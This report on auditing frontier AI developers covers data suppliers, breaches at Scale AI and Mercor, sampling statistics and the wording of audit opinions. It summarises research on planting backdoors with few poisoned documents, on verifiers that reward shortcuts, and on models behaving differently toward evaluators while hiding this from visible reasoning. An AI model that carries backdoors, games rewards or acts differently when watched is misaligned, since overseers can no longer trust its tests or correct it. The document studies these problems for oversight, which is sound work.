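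Suppliers also build training environments, simulated workplaces in which an AI agent attempts a task and a program called a verifier scores the result. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes this as the industry's move beyond labelling. The supplier's verifier determines what training rewards, so if it accepts a shortcut, the model will learn to take it. Such faults occur even in well-known tests. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, after finding substantive problems in 59.4% of 138 tasks it checked. It had picked tasks that models often failed, so the share across the whole set was probably lower.

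### The controls a supplier runs

Mercor had an AI interview Katya before she could start, and its offer required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. These controls help establish who a worker is and make it harder to rent out an account or paste in a chatbot's answers. An auditor could pick 60 workers from the payroll and look for proof of identity, evidence of the qualifications each claimed, and a record of what the supplier did when the software flagged someone.

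A drawback of monitoring is that the software can record whatever is on a worker's screen. Contractors suing Mercor allege that it shared such data with clients, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mercor disputes the lawsuits' claims. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) covers an accusation that Scale AI, another large supplier, spied on the people who train models for it.

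Records of source and consent help show whether the supplier has the right to sell the data. The founder of a failed start-up may own its Slack archive, but the employees who wrote the messages may never have agreed to the sale. A signed purchase contract is therefore weak evidence of consent. An auditor would also want to know what the start-up had promised its staff and customers, and how the supplier removed their names.

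A second group of workers usually reviews the quality of the first group's items, as with Katya's tasks. Developers also run their own checks. 虎嗅网 reports that they now compare models trained with and without a supplier's data, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess. This comparison measures whether the data helps on average and is unlikely to reveal a few harmful items in an otherwise good delivery.

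Suppliers have to keep clients' work separate because the tasks a developer orders reveal what it is trying to teach its models. Katya's managers referred to the customer only as "the client". *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers. Mercor also has Chinese clients, but its chief executive said they account for under 1% of revenue and denied helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Куликова, *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian summary of a Forbes report). Staff can also take secrets with them when they leave. Scale AI has sued Mercor, alleging that a former Scale executive downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, some about a large customer, and shared them with Mercor (Axios, *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor*, 2025).

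Finally, a supplier should keep test questions out of the data it sells. A model trained on the questions in a safety test will get a score that misleads the auditor and anyone else who relies on it. 虎嗅网 reports claims that some firms buy test questions to improve their models' rankings. A supplier can compare its tasks with public tests but not with secret ones, which it should never see. The evaluator who holds a secret test would have to compare it with the developer's copy of the data.

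### How little bad data it takes

A few careless ratings among a million probably make little difference to a model, but deliberate tampering at the same scale can matter. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) measured how many planted documents it takes to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison.

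Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, and they trained each version three times. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, about one six-hundredth of the share that earlier work had assumed.

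Developers mostly use human ratings and expert tasks later in training, to fine-tune an existing model on a much smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. They also note that researchers have studied whether this is feasible less than whether attackers can tamper with the public web.

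These experiments do not show that 250 documents would compromise a frontier model. Frontier models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and the pretraining backdoors caused simple behaviours (gibberish or a switch from English to German). Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic safety training, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the one they tracked. The figure of 250 is also not a safety threshold, since other behaviours may need more or fewer examples.

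The results undermine judging whether an error is material by the share of the data it affects. The largest poisoned dataset in the study was more than 99.999% clean, a level that would normally satisfy an auditor.

Later work raises a separate problem with inspecting data item by item. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned a model on 90 personal details that matched Hitler's biography. Each detail was harmless and none identified him on its own, so a reviewer who read them separately could reasonably have approved them all. Yet the fine-tuned model adopted his persona and gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

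### Breaches at Scale AI and Mercor

In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept confidential project documents for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Scale then disabled public sharing. Google was already moving work elsewhere, reportedly because Meta had agreed to buy 49% of Scale.

The Mercor breach of 2026 was more serious. Hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Mercor told its workers in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had used this code to enter some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and had downloaded personal information. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers among the exposed data. If that is right, some of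 the stolen data came from a control against cheating.

It is less certain whether the breach exposed the developers' secrets. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). Reports that the data included customers' datasets were unconfirmed at the time. Meta's spokesman confirmed that the company had paused its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

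Mercor's notice describes theft and does not mention any change to training data. But a change would threaten a claim about what a model learned more than theft would, and an intruder who can download files can sometimes edit them. An auditor whose client took deliveries from Mercor that spring should ask whether the affected systems held training tasks and whether the intruder could have altered them. If the developer or Mercor recorded a hash of each file before 24 March, comparing hashes would show whether any of those files had since changed.

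Only some information about Mercor's assurance reports is public. Mercor's *Security GRC Lead* (2026), a September job advertisement, describes a continuous SOC 2 Type 2 programme. The company was still setting up ISO 27001, an international security certification, and wanted its first specialist in governance, risk and compliance. The advertisement also lists a "customer-data-deletion gap" among the issues to work on. It does not establish which reports Mercor held in March.

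LiteLLM had SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications before the attack. Its chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would have both redone, and an independent auditor has since validated a new SOC 2 report, according to LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. Strike Graph, a compliance vendor, writes that the earlier certifications came through Delve, a start-up that was then involved in a scandal. If so, the case shows why auditors must, under ISA 402, vet another auditor before relying on its report. Either way, Mercor's auditor might well have treated LiteLLM as an ordinary vendor and never read its report.

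### Certifying the supplier

Developers have more influence over data suppliers than over cloud companies, because a few developers provide much of the suppliers' revenue. In its advertisement, Mercor calls compliance a condition of every contract worth more than $50 million. It expects a customer audit about once a quarter and wants someone who has been through an audit by a Big Four accounting firm for a frontier customer. An inclusive examination is therefore much more realistic at a data supplier than at Amazon or Microsoft.

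A certificate would also help when one supplier's fault affects several developers. Irregular, the testing firm whose misconfigured environment let Claude reach the internet, was also behind incidents with OpenAI's and Meta's models. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the firm declined to say whether the same flaw had affected other clients. If an auditor had found the flaw in a Type 2 examination, the report would have listed it as an exception, and every client could have requested that report.

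Most SOC 2 reports concentrate on security. They can help a developer judge whether an intruder could enter the supplier's systems, but not whether a medical task credited to a cardiologist was written by one. To cover authorship, the supplier would have to add processing integrity to the examination and describe its controls over who writes and reviews each item. The AICPA's draft points of focus on training data may encourage suppliers to do this.

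The examination would also need a provenance record for each batch the supplier delivers. The record should list the workers and reviewers, the dates, any AI tools they used, the licence or consent behind the material, and a hash of the delivered files. The developer should add which training runs used the files. An auditor could then pick items from the training set and ask for their history, and check that a sample of items rejected by reviewers never reached the training set.

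If records link each worker's items to the models trained on them, a developer that learns two years later that a worker was dishonest can find every affected model. The supplier and developer would have to keep these records for as long as anyone uses a model trained on the data. The law requires much less. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they bought or licensed it, but nobody can use a summary to trace a worker's items to a particular model.

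An auditor with this evidence could conclude that the supplier checked the identity of everyone who wrote the data lots used to train a given model, and that reviewers followed the stated procedure. The auditor would name the lots and their production dates. The auditor could not conclude that the lots contain nothing harmful, because a worker with a genuine identity and a real degree can still plant something that reviewers miss. If the auditor carves the supplier out instead, the audit report should state the assumption that the supplier's controls worked when it produced the data. The usual assumption, that they worked during the audit period, would cover the wrong months.

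### Sampling each delivery

Testing samples on delivery gives the developer evidence about the data itself. Suppose a supplier delivers a lot of one million items, 250 of them bad, and a reviewer reads 1,000 chosen at random. Each item has a 0.025% chance of being bad, so the chance of finding at least one bad item is:

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000)^1,000 = 1 − 0.99975^1,000 ≈ 22%.

The reviewer would miss all 250 bad items almost four times out of five. If a sample of 1,000 contains no bad items, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of the lot, or 3,000 items, are bad. The table covers other lot sizes, each with 250 bad items, assuming the reviewer recognises every bad item on sight.

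| Items in the lot | Chance that a sample of 1,000 finds a bad one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | About 120 |
| 100,000 | 92% | About 1,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 22% | About 12,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.25% | About 1.2 million |

Because the number of bad items is fixed, the reviewer always has to read about 1.2% of the lot. That is easy for a few thousand expert tasks, can be expensive for larger lots, and is infeasible for pretraining text. If a lawyer at $400 an hour spent an hour on each of 12,000 items, the review would cost $4.8 million. If the reviewer noticed only half the bad items in the sample, the 22% would fall to about 12%. No sample size helps with items that are harmless individually, like those in Betley's experiment.

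A computer program can screen the whole lot first. Suppose it flags only 5% of the bad items and wrongly flags one good item in a thousand. It would flag about 1,000 of the million items, and 12 or 13 of those would be bad. A random sample of the same size would contain a bad item only about a quarter of the time. The program loses this advantage if all the planted items are of a kind it misses, and a careful attacker would try to plant only such items.

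Sampling is therefore good evidence about common faults, such as wrong answers, missing consent forms or tasks copied from a public test. An auditor could write that, with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of the items in a lot lacked a record of consent. But a clean sample cannot show that nobody tampered with a large lot. The auditor should draw the sample from the files actually used in training, since the developer may have filtered or added to the delivery. This requires access to parts of the training data, which Brundage and colleagues propose.

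### Testing the finished model

Tests of the finished model cover every supplier's data at once and require no supplier's cooperation, so they can be run even if a supplier has closed and lost its records. Their results also last longer in one respect than a report covering a set period, because a test of one version of the model remains evidence about that version until the developer changes it, regardless of when the data was made.

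Testers can find faults that show in ordinary use. For example, they can measure how often a model gives dangerous medical advice, or check whether it cheats on tasks where a faulty verifier would have let it cheat in training. Backdoors are much harder to find because the model behaves normally until someone supplies the trigger. Souly and colleagues point out that typical evaluations can fail to detect them. Guessing the trigger is impractical. Ten lower-case letters can form about 1.4 × 10^14 strings, and a billion prompts, each with a different string, would cover less than 0.001% of them.

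In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that improves on guessing. It looks for signs of a trigger inside a model, using poisoned models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner needs access to the weights, which a frontier developer could give an auditor. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same response, so a clean scan is useful evidence against backdoors of that kind but weak evidence against others.

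An auditor could use such tests to report how the model behaved on stated prompts and that a named scanner found no trigger, but not to conclude that the model has no backdoor. The results also would not establish where the data came from or whether the people in it consented, because a model trained on stolen emails can still behave well.

The search is much easier if provenance records can narrow it. If a supplier admits that one of its contractors tampered with tasks, and the records link that contractor to 4,000 items, testers can look for repeated phrases in those items and try them on the model. The developer can also compare small models trained with and without those items. Without the records, the developer would have to search everything the supplier delivered.

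## What an audit opinion on a frontier model can truthfully say

By the end of an engagement, an auditor may have tested the developer's access controls, read two cloud companies' SOC 2 reports, traced some training data to the people who wrote it, and collected test results for the model. Each piece of evidence covers particular machines, months or files, and most of it depends on another firm's work. Readers want to know about the model, and whether the evidence supports a statement about it depends first on how the developer words its claim.

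### How the claim decides the form of the opinion

An auditor who finds a claim correct in all material respects gives an unmodified, or clean, opinion. An auditor who accepts the claim except for a stated matter gives a qualified opinion, and one who concludes that the claim is wrong gives an adverse opinion. An auditor who lacks the evidence to form an opinion issues a disclaimer.

Under the IAASB's rules, the auditor's choice among these forms depends on whether the problem is an error or missing evidence, and whether its effects are pervasive. Effects are pervasive if they extend beyond specific aspects of the subject, cover a substantial part of it or are fundamental to readers' understanding. The American standard on examinations, AT-C 205, uses much the same scheme.

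A carve-out excludes the cloud company's controls from the developer's claim, so the cloud company's refusal to open its records does not stop the auditor from giving an unmodified opinion. But the refusal is a scope limitation if the developer claimed that no unapproved person could read the weights on any machine, including the cloud company's.

| Does the claim include the provider's controls? | What the auditor learned about them | Form of opinion, if all else is in order |
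|---|---|---|
| No, and the description discloses this | Nothing | Unmodified, with a condition |
| Yes | They worked | Unmodified |
| Yes | Too little, but the effect is confined | Qualified |
| Yes | Too little, and the effect could be pervasive | Disclaimer |
| Yes | They failed, with a confined effect | Qualified |
| Yes | They failed, with a pervasive effect | Adverse |

For the secrecy of model weights, a disclaimer will usually be more honest than a qualified opinion. A thief needs only one copy, so an opinion that the weights were secret, except possibly at one of the two companies that held them, gives readers almost nothing to rely on. A qualified opinion about which model customers received can still be useful, because missing evidence about one sales platform affects only that platform's customers.

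The developer can also switch to a carve-out when a provider refuses access, so rewording its claim can turn a likely disclaimer into a clean opinion. This is honest if the developer also withdraws the broader claim. If the developer still promises on its website that the weights are secure everywhere, the clean opinion covers a narrower claim that few readers will ever see, and the auditor should insist on a correction.

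Qualified opinions on SOC reports are fairly uncommon. *The evolution of SOC reporting*, by the accounting and advisory firm CBIZ, describes the firm's 2024 benchmark study, which found that auditors had qualified 10.9% of opinions, up from 8% a year earlier. The leading cause was failed reviews of user access, in which a company checks whether people with access to a system still need it. A claim about model weights depends heavily on that control. CBIZ also found reports with many exceptions and no qualification. Auditors must explain why they qualified an opinion but not why they didn't, so readers have to review the exceptions themselves.

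### Findings without an opinion

Some evidence is useful even though it doesn't support an opinion. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the accountant agree on specific steps, the accountant carries them out and reports the results, and readers draw their own conclusions. Under the American standard, AT-C 215, the client must acknowledge that the procedures are appropriate for the engagement's purpose. The findings must be factual. For example, an accountant who asked two cloud companies how many chips the developer had rented in March could report that one company's figure matched the developer's records and the other's was 340 chips higher. The accountant could not add that the developer's records were broadly reliable.

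If a cloud company refuses to answer, the accountant reports the refusal. The accountant gives no conclusion that would need to be qualified, so the method is practical where providers cooperate only in part. It also suits new technical tests, such as checking a model's identity from its answers, because accountants have no settled criteria for how much of this evidence is enough.

But the developer helps choose the steps, and could leave out the one most likely to produce a damaging finding. A reader who skips the first page can also mistake a report of ten successful procedures for a clean opinion. The same risk applies to Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for AAL-1, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence of a dangerous ability. Although this is a conclusion rather than a bare finding, it is only as strong as the testing done in those three weeks.

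### When every condition probably holds

A carve-out opinion leaves readers with conditions to check, and they may overlook that a conclusion can be improbable even when each condition it depends on is probable. For example, a claim about weights might depend on effective controls at two cloud companies, the owner of one of the data halls, and the chip maker whose keys certify the servers. If each of these four conditions has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold depends on how the failures are related.

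- If no two failures ever happen together, the four 5% risks add up, and all four conditions hold with probability 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 80%.
- If the failures are independent, the probability is 0.95^4 ≈ 81%.
- If the failures always happen together, it is 95%.

These figures are only illustrative. Auditing standards assign no such numbers to providers' controls, and "reasonable assurance" is not a technical term for 95%.

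In practice the failures are probably linked, since two cloud companies may install the same faulty firmware or employ the same careless auditor. Shared causes like these tend to raise the probability above 81%. They also make a second clean report less reassuring than it looks, because both reports could be wrong for the same reason.

The more conditions there are, the harder it is to be sure that all of them hold. With ten conditions, each 95% likely to hold, the probability that all of them hold is between 50% and 95%, and about 60% if they are independent. For a reader to be 95% sure that all four conditions above hold, however they are related, each would have to be 98.75% likely.

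The 81% applies to a reader who ignores the conditions in the auditor's opinion and concludes that the controls over the weights worked everywhere, not to the opinion itself. If a condition fails, the reports no longer give a reason to think the controls would have stopped a thief, but that doesn't mean anyone stole the weights. The calculation leaves out tasks that nobody listed, such as supervising the cloud administrators who repair servers.

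### The quality of the reports underneath

Readers will often base their estimate for each condition on another auditor's SOC 2 report, so the quality of those reports matters too. American accounting firms check one another's work through the AICPA's peer review programme, usually every three years. Reviewers call an engagement nonconforming if the firm's work or report departed from professional standards in any material respect.

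According to the AICPA's *Annual Report on Oversight* (2025), reviewers found 15 of 214 SOC engagements nonconforming in 2022 (7%), 37 of 236 in 2023 (16%) and 41 of 216 in 2024 (19%). The rate across all engagements stayed at 12–13% over those years. The rate for agreed-upon procedures was 10% in 2024.

A firm can break the standards by testing too little and still be right that a company's controls worked, so the 19% nonconformity rate doesn't mean that 19% of SOC reports are false. Reviewers also consider risk when they choose engagements, so the sample may not represent all reports. In Virginia, reviewers examined 21 SOC reports and found none nonconforming, according to VSCPA, the state's society of accountants. If each report had independently had a 19% chance of failing review, the chance of all 21 passing would have been about 1%. Poor work may therefore be concentrated in certain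 firms, though one state's figures are weak evidence for that.

Peer reviewers can also miss bad work. In 2024 the AICPA had specialists re-examine 75 engagements that peer reviewers had already checked. The specialists found 20 nonconforming engagements, and the peer reviewers had caught 12 of them, or 60%. Most such re-examinations concern benefit plans and government grants rather than SOC reports, so that rate may not be a good estimate for SOC reports.

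The AICPA's main worry in 2026 has been mass-produced SOC 2 reports. Dozens of software vendors sell tools that collect evidence for SOC 2 examinations, and some refer clients to accounting firms and promise a report in weeks or even hours. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, in the Journal of Accountancy, cites a director at Schellman who says some firms' reports are identical apart from the client's logo. Schellman competes with those firms, and the AICPA, which publishes the journal, represents accountants whose fees the vendors are driving down. The vendors say their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible. The accountants quoted agree that collecting evidence automatically can help, and object mainly to the pressure to skip the thinking.

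In May 2026 the AICPA alerted peer reviewers to SOC 2 engagements that look the same across clients. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not conform to the standards, because the auditor has not responded to each company's own risks. A reviewer cannot detect this from one file, so a reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, may compare about five engagements from different partners.

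The best-known accusation of this kind in 2026 concerns Delve, the compliance start-up through which LiteLLM reportedly obtained its earlier certifications. In March an anonymous group called DeepDelver published *Delve*, which accused the company of writing auditors' conclusions in advance and using firms that approved them without real checks. Corporate Compliance Insights reports the group's claim that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors. Delve denied the allegations. According to Infinity Compliance (2026), it said that it had never signed an audit report, that independent auditors made the final decisions, and that the accusations stemmed from a cyberattack and a misrepresentation of internal data. The leaked spreadsheet reportedly contained drafts, which an auditor could have changed before signing. The allegation that the reports were unsound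 is therefore serious but unconfirmed.

Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) notes that the AICPA has a public database of firms' peer review status, where a developer's auditor can look up the firm that signed the cloud company's report. The auditor can also check how the report describes its tests. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* treats generic wording as a sign of shallow testing, and says that inspecting records or repeating a procedure is generally more persuasive than asking questions. If the entry for administrator access is "inquired of management", the auditor knows only that a manager said the control worked. An entry such as "inspected the approvals for 40 sessions" is far better evidence. Plante Moran and KPMG both sell these examinations, but following this advice is free.

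### Whether readers notice the boundary

Even a sound report can mislead a reader who overlooks what it leaves out. Researchers have studied a version of this problem in financial auditing since the 1970s, calling it the "expectation gap." Many readers think an audit guarantees that a company is healthy and free of fraud, which no auditor promises. SOC 2 reports are confidential, which makes them harder to study, and most of the evidence about their readers comes from practitioners' accounts.

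People often seem to mistake SOC 2 reports for certifications. Vendors promise customers "compliance", a term SOC 2 examinations never use, according to a Journal of Accountancy article on fast and easy reports. A podcast from the same journal, with the AICPA's vice president for assurance, explains why a SOC 2 report is not a certification. The distinction matters because a certificate seems to settle a question, but an opinion applies only to a given scope and period, and under certain conditions.

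Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, applied the point to the White House accord in November. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope, performs the tests and issues a favourable report. If the major risks lie outside that scope, customers "might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement of the system". Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and report what they examined and excluded.

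Schellman sells AI assurance, as the article discloses, and would probably gain business from minimum qualifications for assessors. Desai's scenario is hypothetical, and no case or survey supports it. But the argument about scope is sound regardless of who makes it, and the scenario would most likely come true through a carve-out. A developer could exclude every cloud company in one sentence deep in the report and still announce that it had passed an independent audit.

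The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) raises the same concern about audits required by law. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The advocacy group warns that a badly designed system of assessments could protect AI companies more than the public.

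One response is to examine more kinds of evidence together. In October the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, announced an offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The audit software company Fieldguide (2026), which obtained the certification in May, says it involves thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents and at least quarterly tests of the agent's behaviour.

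The pairing combines a SOC 2 auditor's evidence about a company's controls with tests of how its agent responds when someone tries to trick it. Either alone can give a false impression. For a frontier model, though, calling the pairing "comprehensive" overstates what it covers. AIUC-1 tests how an agent behaves, not whether a cloud technician could copy the underlying model's weights or where the training data came from. The SOC 2 examination can still carve out the cloud company's controls. A developer could also change an agent the day after a test, and the changed agent could go untested for nearly three months.

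Desai calls the offering a promising step. Schellman is an accredited AIUC-1 auditor, which gives it a stake in the standard's success. AIUC accredits the auditors itself, an arrangement with less independence than most certification schemes have. It also sells insurance, which gives it some reason to be strict, since an insurer pays when an agent it approved causes losses.

### A worked report: access to the weights

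An example shows how the wording changes with the evidence. Fernhill, an invented developer, has one model, F-1, and rents computers from two cloud companies, North and South. North provides a hall that only Fernhill uses. South runs F-1 on a shared site and also sells it through South's own platform. Fernhill bought training data from a publisher, an annotation firm and a broker that sold the emails and chats of failed companies. Fernhill wants an auditor to report on January to June 2026.

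Fernhill's first claim is that F-1's weights are protected. To give the auditor something to measure, Fernhill restates this as a claim that only people and programs on its approved list could read the weights.

At Fernhill, the auditor checks that every change to the list was approved and that every release of a decryption key had a valid attestation report. North's contract has an audit clause, so the auditor uses the inclusive method there and inspects the approval and the command record for all 112 administrator sessions on Fernhill's machines. South's contract has no such clause, but South offers a SOC 2 report whose period ends on 31 March and which carves out its landlord's controls.

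If the claim covered every machine, the auditor would have no evidence about South's controls from April to June and little about Fernhill's machines there before that. The likely result is a disclaimer. Fernhill knows this before the engagement begins and limits the claim to its own controls and North's, with South's as an assumption. The opinion can then be unmodified:

> We examined Fernhill's and North's controls over access to the weights of F-1 from 1 January to 30 June 2026. South also held copies of the weights, but we did not examine its controls or its landlord's. In our opinion, the controls we examined operated effectively. In our opinion, they also gave reasonable assurance that only people and programs on Fernhill's approved list could read the weights, provided that the controls Fernhill assumes at South and its landlord operated effectively too.

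Fernhill's marketing department might prefer this:

> An independent audit has confirmed that F-1's weights were secure throughout the first half of 2026.

This omits the condition about South, where a thief could have taken the same file. It also presents reasonable assurance as confirmation and brings back the word "secure", which the auditor never had criteria for.

### A worked report: the model that customers receive

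Fernhill next claims that customers received the version of F-1 that outside evaluators had tested in December. To meet the criteria, the weights must have the same hash as the tested copy, and the service must use the same version of the content filters.

On Fernhill's own service, the auditor can test both the weights and the filters. The evaluators recorded the hash of the weights, Fernhill's servers log the hash of whatever they load, and an automatic control blocks any other version. South's platform handles about a fifth of all requests, and South will not release its deployment records. In June the auditor opens ordinary customer accounts there, runs identity tests on 299 requests, and finds no substitute. These tests are good evidence about the weights South used in June, but they provide no evidence about January to May and little about the filters.

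Fernhill could carve out South's platform again but decides not to, because many customers buy F-1 there and would notice. The claim therefore covers South, and the missing records are a scope limitation. The auditor judges the effect to be confined, since the other four-fifths of requests never passed through South, and qualifies the opinion:

> South did not give us its deployment records, so we could not determine which version of F-1 its platform served from January to May 2026, or which content filters it used from January to June. South handled about a fifth of requests to F-1. In our opinion, except for the possible effects of this matter, customers received the version of F-1 and the content filters that the evaluators tested.

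Another auditor might consider a fifth of all requests too large a share for an exception. If South had handled four-fifths of them, a disclaimer would be hard to avoid.

An overstated version could read:

> Auditors found that every customer received the same safe model that independent experts had tested.

The phrase "every customer" leaves out the exception. The word "safe" also adds a new claim, since the evaluators reported scores on particular tests and the auditor examined only whether the model was the same.

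Less obviously, the sentence implies that customers saw the same behaviour as the experts. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the research lab Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models adapt to the person they seem to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Newer models no longer revealed in their visible reasoning that they had recognised the person. F-1 could therefore treat evaluators differently from customers even if its weights were identical in the test and in use. A correct opinion on the model's identity would not rule this out.

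### A worked report: the excluded data

Fernhill also says it trained F-1 on no patient records. A single patient record would make this false, so the auditor would need evidence about all the training data. The publisher and the annotation firm kept provenance records, but the broker closed in 2025 and left no records showing how it screened the emails and chats. Fernhill also trained F-1 on text from the public web, where leaked medical files sometimes appear.

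An auditor who accepted the claim as it stands would probably have to disclaim an opinion. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), an opinion article on the FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. The broker kept no such records, and nobody can create them now. With them, the auditor could at least have given an opinion on the broker's screening.

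Fernhill therefore commissions agreed-upon procedures on the 5 million items from its three suppliers. The accountant runs a screening program on all of them, reads whatever it flags, and reads another 3,000 items chosen at random. To measure how much the program misses, the accountant also adds 200 known patient records to a copy of the files. The report could read:

> We give no opinion on whether Fernhill trained F-1 on patient records, and we did not examine text from the public web. The screening program flagged 310 of the suppliers' 5 million items. We read these and 3,000 others chosen at random, and found no patient records. To test the program, we added 200 patient records to a copy of the files, and it flagged 184 of them.

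These numbers are more useful to readers than an opinion, but they need careful interpretation. If the accountant recognises a patient record on sight, the random sample supports 95% confidence that fewer than about 5,000 of the items (0.1%) were patient records. The screening result seems much stronger. The program missed 8% of the added records, so the chance of it missing two real ones would be only 0.08^2, or 0.64%. A reader might conclude that the files contain at most one patient record.

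That inference would be right only if the real records resembled the added ones and the program's misses were independent of each other. The program might miss a clinic's Polish notes every time, and the broker could have supplied thousands of them. The accountant leaves the inference to readers because there is no evidence for either assumption.

Fernhill's overstated version would be short:

> Independent accountants have verified that F-1 was not trained on patient records.

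The accountants gave no opinion, so they did not verify this. The sentence also covers the web text, which they did not examine, and its promise is absolute even though it is based on a program that missed 16 of 200 known records.

### Three reports on one model

A customer who receives all three documents has to check that they concern the same version of F-1 before combining them. The hash connects the evaluators' copy of F-1 to the one on Fernhill's servers, and the auditor should also give it in the report on access to the weights. If Fernhill had released an updated F-1 under the same name in April, a report on the old weights and a report on the new ones could both be accurate, but their combined findings would describe neither version.

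The data report is harder to connect. The accountant examined files that Fernhill identified as F-1's training data. The claim that F-1 was trained on those files and no others is separate, and the evidence for it is mostly Fernhill's own training logs. The data report should therefore appear beside the two opinions as findings about those files, and should not be used to support a joint conclusion about F-1.

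The customer can combine the two opinions and fairly say that from January to June customers of Fernhill's own service received the version the evaluators had tested, and that Fernhill and North had effective controls over who could read its weights. The customer cannot extend either claim to South, or conclude from them that the model is safe. An auditor who wanted to give one opinion on the entire model would have to take responsibility for evidence that South has refused to provide.

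The public may see only a summary, which the developer might edit. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, who expects redaction to be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one.

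Fernhill could argue that its contract with South is proprietary and remove South from the summary of the report on its weights. It may have good reason to withhold the name, since a list of hosts would help a thief. But if it also removed the fact that a company the auditor had not examined held copies of the weights, readers would not see that the opinion was conditional. An auditor can agree to withhold South's name but should refuse to let Fernhill publish the opinion without disclosing that an unexamined company held copies.
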